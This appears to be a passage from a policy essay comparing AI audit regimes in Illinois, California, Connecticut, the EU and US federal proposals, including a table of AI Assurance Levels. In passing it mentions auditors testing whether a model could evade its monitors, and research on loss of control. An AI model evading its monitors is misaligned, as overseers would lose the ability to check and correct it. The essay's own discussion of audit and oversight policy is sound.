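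The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the auditor will know more than the officials who have to decide whether to act.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations, so an auditor's finding could lead to a fine, but the fines are small. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save as much by skipping its first audit as it would pay in fines. Bad publicity would probably deter developers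 more than the fines would.

### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a status for evaluators called independent verification organization (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for this status by January 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

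An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It does not have to report its findings about any developer, so the public may learn very little about the models.

Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a state AI safety commission and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", but legislators dropped both provisions.

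A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, nor New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, requires independent audits.

Connecticut's HB 5222, a broader consumer protection law, creates a pilot that the state's Department of Consumer Protection will run with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department then approves or rejects the application. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, described the scheme differently,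 as checking products against safety standards set by the state.

Measurable targets would avoid the vagueness of many company frameworks. But an IVO that needs customers has a reason to propose targets those customers can easily meet, and the law has no specific rule on who pays the IVO. The department can revoke an IVO's approval if a serious flaw in its methods allows a verified model to cause the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

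Connecticut gives developers a narrower legal benefit than California does. A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the IVO assessed. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Few other arrangements have legal consequences for a developer that ignores an evaluator's finding.

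| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Connecticut HB 5222 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to get an audit | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who can do it | A competent third party with no financial interest | Designated IVOs | Up to five approved IVOs |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | No specific rule |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | No guaranteed access | No guaranteed access |
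| What becomes public | Summary and redacted report | State's criteria for IVOs | Participation must be transparent |
| Main penalty | Up to $3 million per repeat violation | Evaluator can lose its status | Evaluator can lose its approval |

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, which may be too soon to show whether verified models cause less harm. Other states are at an earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs and that an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

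### European rules and the power to enforce them

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, but the Act lets them do the testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for outside testing. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in another way. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared.

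Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe and poses no greater risk. It can also skip the test if it searched early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, developers may be able to use this second exemption often.

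The code also commits companies to giving some outside evaluators free access to models after release. The companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. Illinois does not offer this limited safe harbour.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois.

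### Promises to the White House

In the White House accord of 2026, developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That wording could cover a consulting firm's review of paperwork or a nonprofit's tests of an unreleased model. The December pledge by six companies to hire an external auditor by the end of the month is more specific, but it sets no deadline for the audit itself. A company could keep that pledge by signing a contract and then wait years for a report.

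A company that broke one of these pledges would face embarrassment but no set penalty. Regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as consumer deception, though a promise this loose would be hard to enforce. Developers have already weakened their voluntary promises to pause development, so these pledges may not last either. Their advantage is that they call for auditors a year before Illinois does.

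### Federal bills and the threat to state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would audit frontier developers twice a year. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. A small nonprofit might need that protection to take on the work, but people harmed by a careless audit would be unable to sue the auditor.

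The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this restriction could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it took effect in early 2027, it could cancel the first two years of Illinois audits. Such an override has opponents in both Republican and Democratic states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called it a "non-starter".

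In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would get an independent audit every year, while licensed IVOs would assess very large ones on an ongoing basis. The bill had not advanced past introduction by October, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports civil penalties of up to $10 million for defying such an order. The Secretary's power would come closer than any of the state laws to California's power to keep Volkswagen's new diesels off the market. However, California could withhold a certificate simply because it doubted Volkswagen's explanation, while the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

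Even if a federal audit law did not override the Illinois one, Illinois allows developers to comply by following the federal law instead, if the state agency has designated that law's audit and reporting requirements as equivalent or stricter.

The draft appeared a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in probably did not prompt these proposals, though it may have added urgency. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in on 21 July, the same day that Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill on testing models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

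### How much assurance each law could provide

Independent audits can justify very different levels of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with outside access to the model and a little internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
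| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, interviews and deeper access to models | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, apart from unknown ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

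For example, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff had followed the release procedure. An auditor could not expect to catch most deliberate concealment below AAL-3. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

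Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year, and that the two highest levels might be practical in 2027 with heavy investment.

Audits under the Illinois law could reach AAL-2 at best. Auditors can see internal materials and must assess internal controls in detail, which goes well beyond AAL-1. But a cautious developer and an undemanding auditor could probably satisfy the law with documents and a few interviews, without the model tests that even AAL-1 includes. The audits cannot reach AAL-3 while developers pay their own auditors, because AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone else.

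An audit under California's law could reach any level or never take place. In Connecticut, the level will depend on what the five IVOs propose and how much access developers agree to give them. The outside tests in the European code focus on particular models, so they resemble AAL-1, though the Commission could use its own powers to go further. The federal bill's ongoing assessments would suit AAL-2, and perhaps AAL-3 if evaluators could examine any part of a company without depending on it for money. The White House pledges don't guarantee even AAL-1.

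An AAL-2 audit could therefore miss fraud like Volkswagen's. It should still catch carelessness, missing records and selective reporting of test results, which are probably more common.

### Who shaped the laws, and who will get the work

Civil society groups helped shape these laws, mostly as advocates and advisers. Fathom promoted the IVO model in Connecticut and welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Its 2025 survey found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, though Fathom's advocacy for them makes it a less reliable source on their popularity. In California, the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, traces the law to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel on AI.

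Evaluators' test results are harder to connect to particular clauses. METR and similar groups have spent years studying loss of control and AI help with weapons, the same risks that Illinois and the federal proposals cover, but developers' own safety policies cover much the same risks. Kalkar and colleagues worry that laws focused on catastrophe let developers set the agenda and neglect more common harms.

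An Illinois audit would not cover the Center for Countering Digital Hate's findings about suicidal teenagers. Brundage and colleagues find that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm, which the European code partly covers. Connecticut's pilot could cover them because it includes personal injury in general.

All three state laws allow audits by organizations other than large audit firms. California's definition of an auditor expressly includes nonprofits and academic institutions, and Illinois accepts any competent third party. Illinois also allows developers to pay their auditors but doesn't require it, so METR could audit a developer without accepting its money.

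In practice, large firms have several advantages. Illinois auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accounting firms already know. They must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier AI safety, and a large firm can gain that experience by hiring a few specialists. California requires its agency to align the criteria for IVOs with existing professional audit standards where practicable. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but need not include consumer groups. A large firm can also afford a lawsuit more easily than a nonprofit can.

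Large firms may also have conflicts of interest. Illinois prohibits a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but doesn't define the term. It clearly covers shares, but may not cover the fees a consulting firm earns by helping clients adopt the developer's models.

Nonprofits may be more useful as specialists on a larger team. Brundage and colleagues envision that at AAL-2, a lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for subjects such as biological risk. An accounting firm could check whether staff followed the release procedure while METR tested whether the model could evade its monitors. But the lead auditor would decide what to ask the nonprofit and how much of its answer to include.

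The three laws help uninvited testers the least, because none of them stops a developer from suing uninvited testers or closing their accounts. These testers can still compare a developer's published framework with how its public product behaves. If they find that the developer has broken its framework, they can take the evidence to the Illinois attorney general, though they cannot sue under the Illinois law themselves.

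### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners who want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think evaluation does more harm than good. Leading AI researchers have warned of human extinction but disagree widely about how likely it is. The campaigners argue that a company working under that much uncertainty should have to prove its work safe before continuing. Under outside evaluation, the company instead carries on until somebody else shows that a model is dangerous.

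The campaigners add that evaluators do this work with charitable or public money and depend on developers for access. A reassuring test result can also make legislators less willing to act, even though evaluators accept that their tests cannot show that a model is safe.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a law can put the burden of proof on the developer, and that such a law would need evaluators. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. That rule would not have worked without people who knew how to run and judge drug trials. Legislators are also more likely to require a test that already exists than one that still has to be invented.

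The objection is largely right about the American laws so far. In Illinois a developer must show that it followed its framework, but it can release a model whatever the auditor concludes. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the government would have to show that the danger exists. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill, offered to Congress by Anthropic, that would likewise allow government action only after an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The European code comes closer to what the campaigners want, because companies that sign it agree not to proceed unless they have found the risks acceptable. But the company makes that judgment first, and it is then up to the Commission to challenge it.

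If developers bear the full burden of proving safety, legislators have to decide what counts as proof. If they demanded a certificate of safety today, no frontier model could get one, and the law would amount to a ban. The campaigners would welcome a ban, but most of the legislators who voted for audits probably would not.

A less demanding law could require the developer to submit a written argument that its model is safe enough. An outside evaluator would look for gaps in the argument, and a regulator could refuse permission to use the model until the developer had filled them. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report resembled the outside evaluation, but Anthropic did not need permission to keep using the model. Under such a law, it would have had to correct its argument before continuing.
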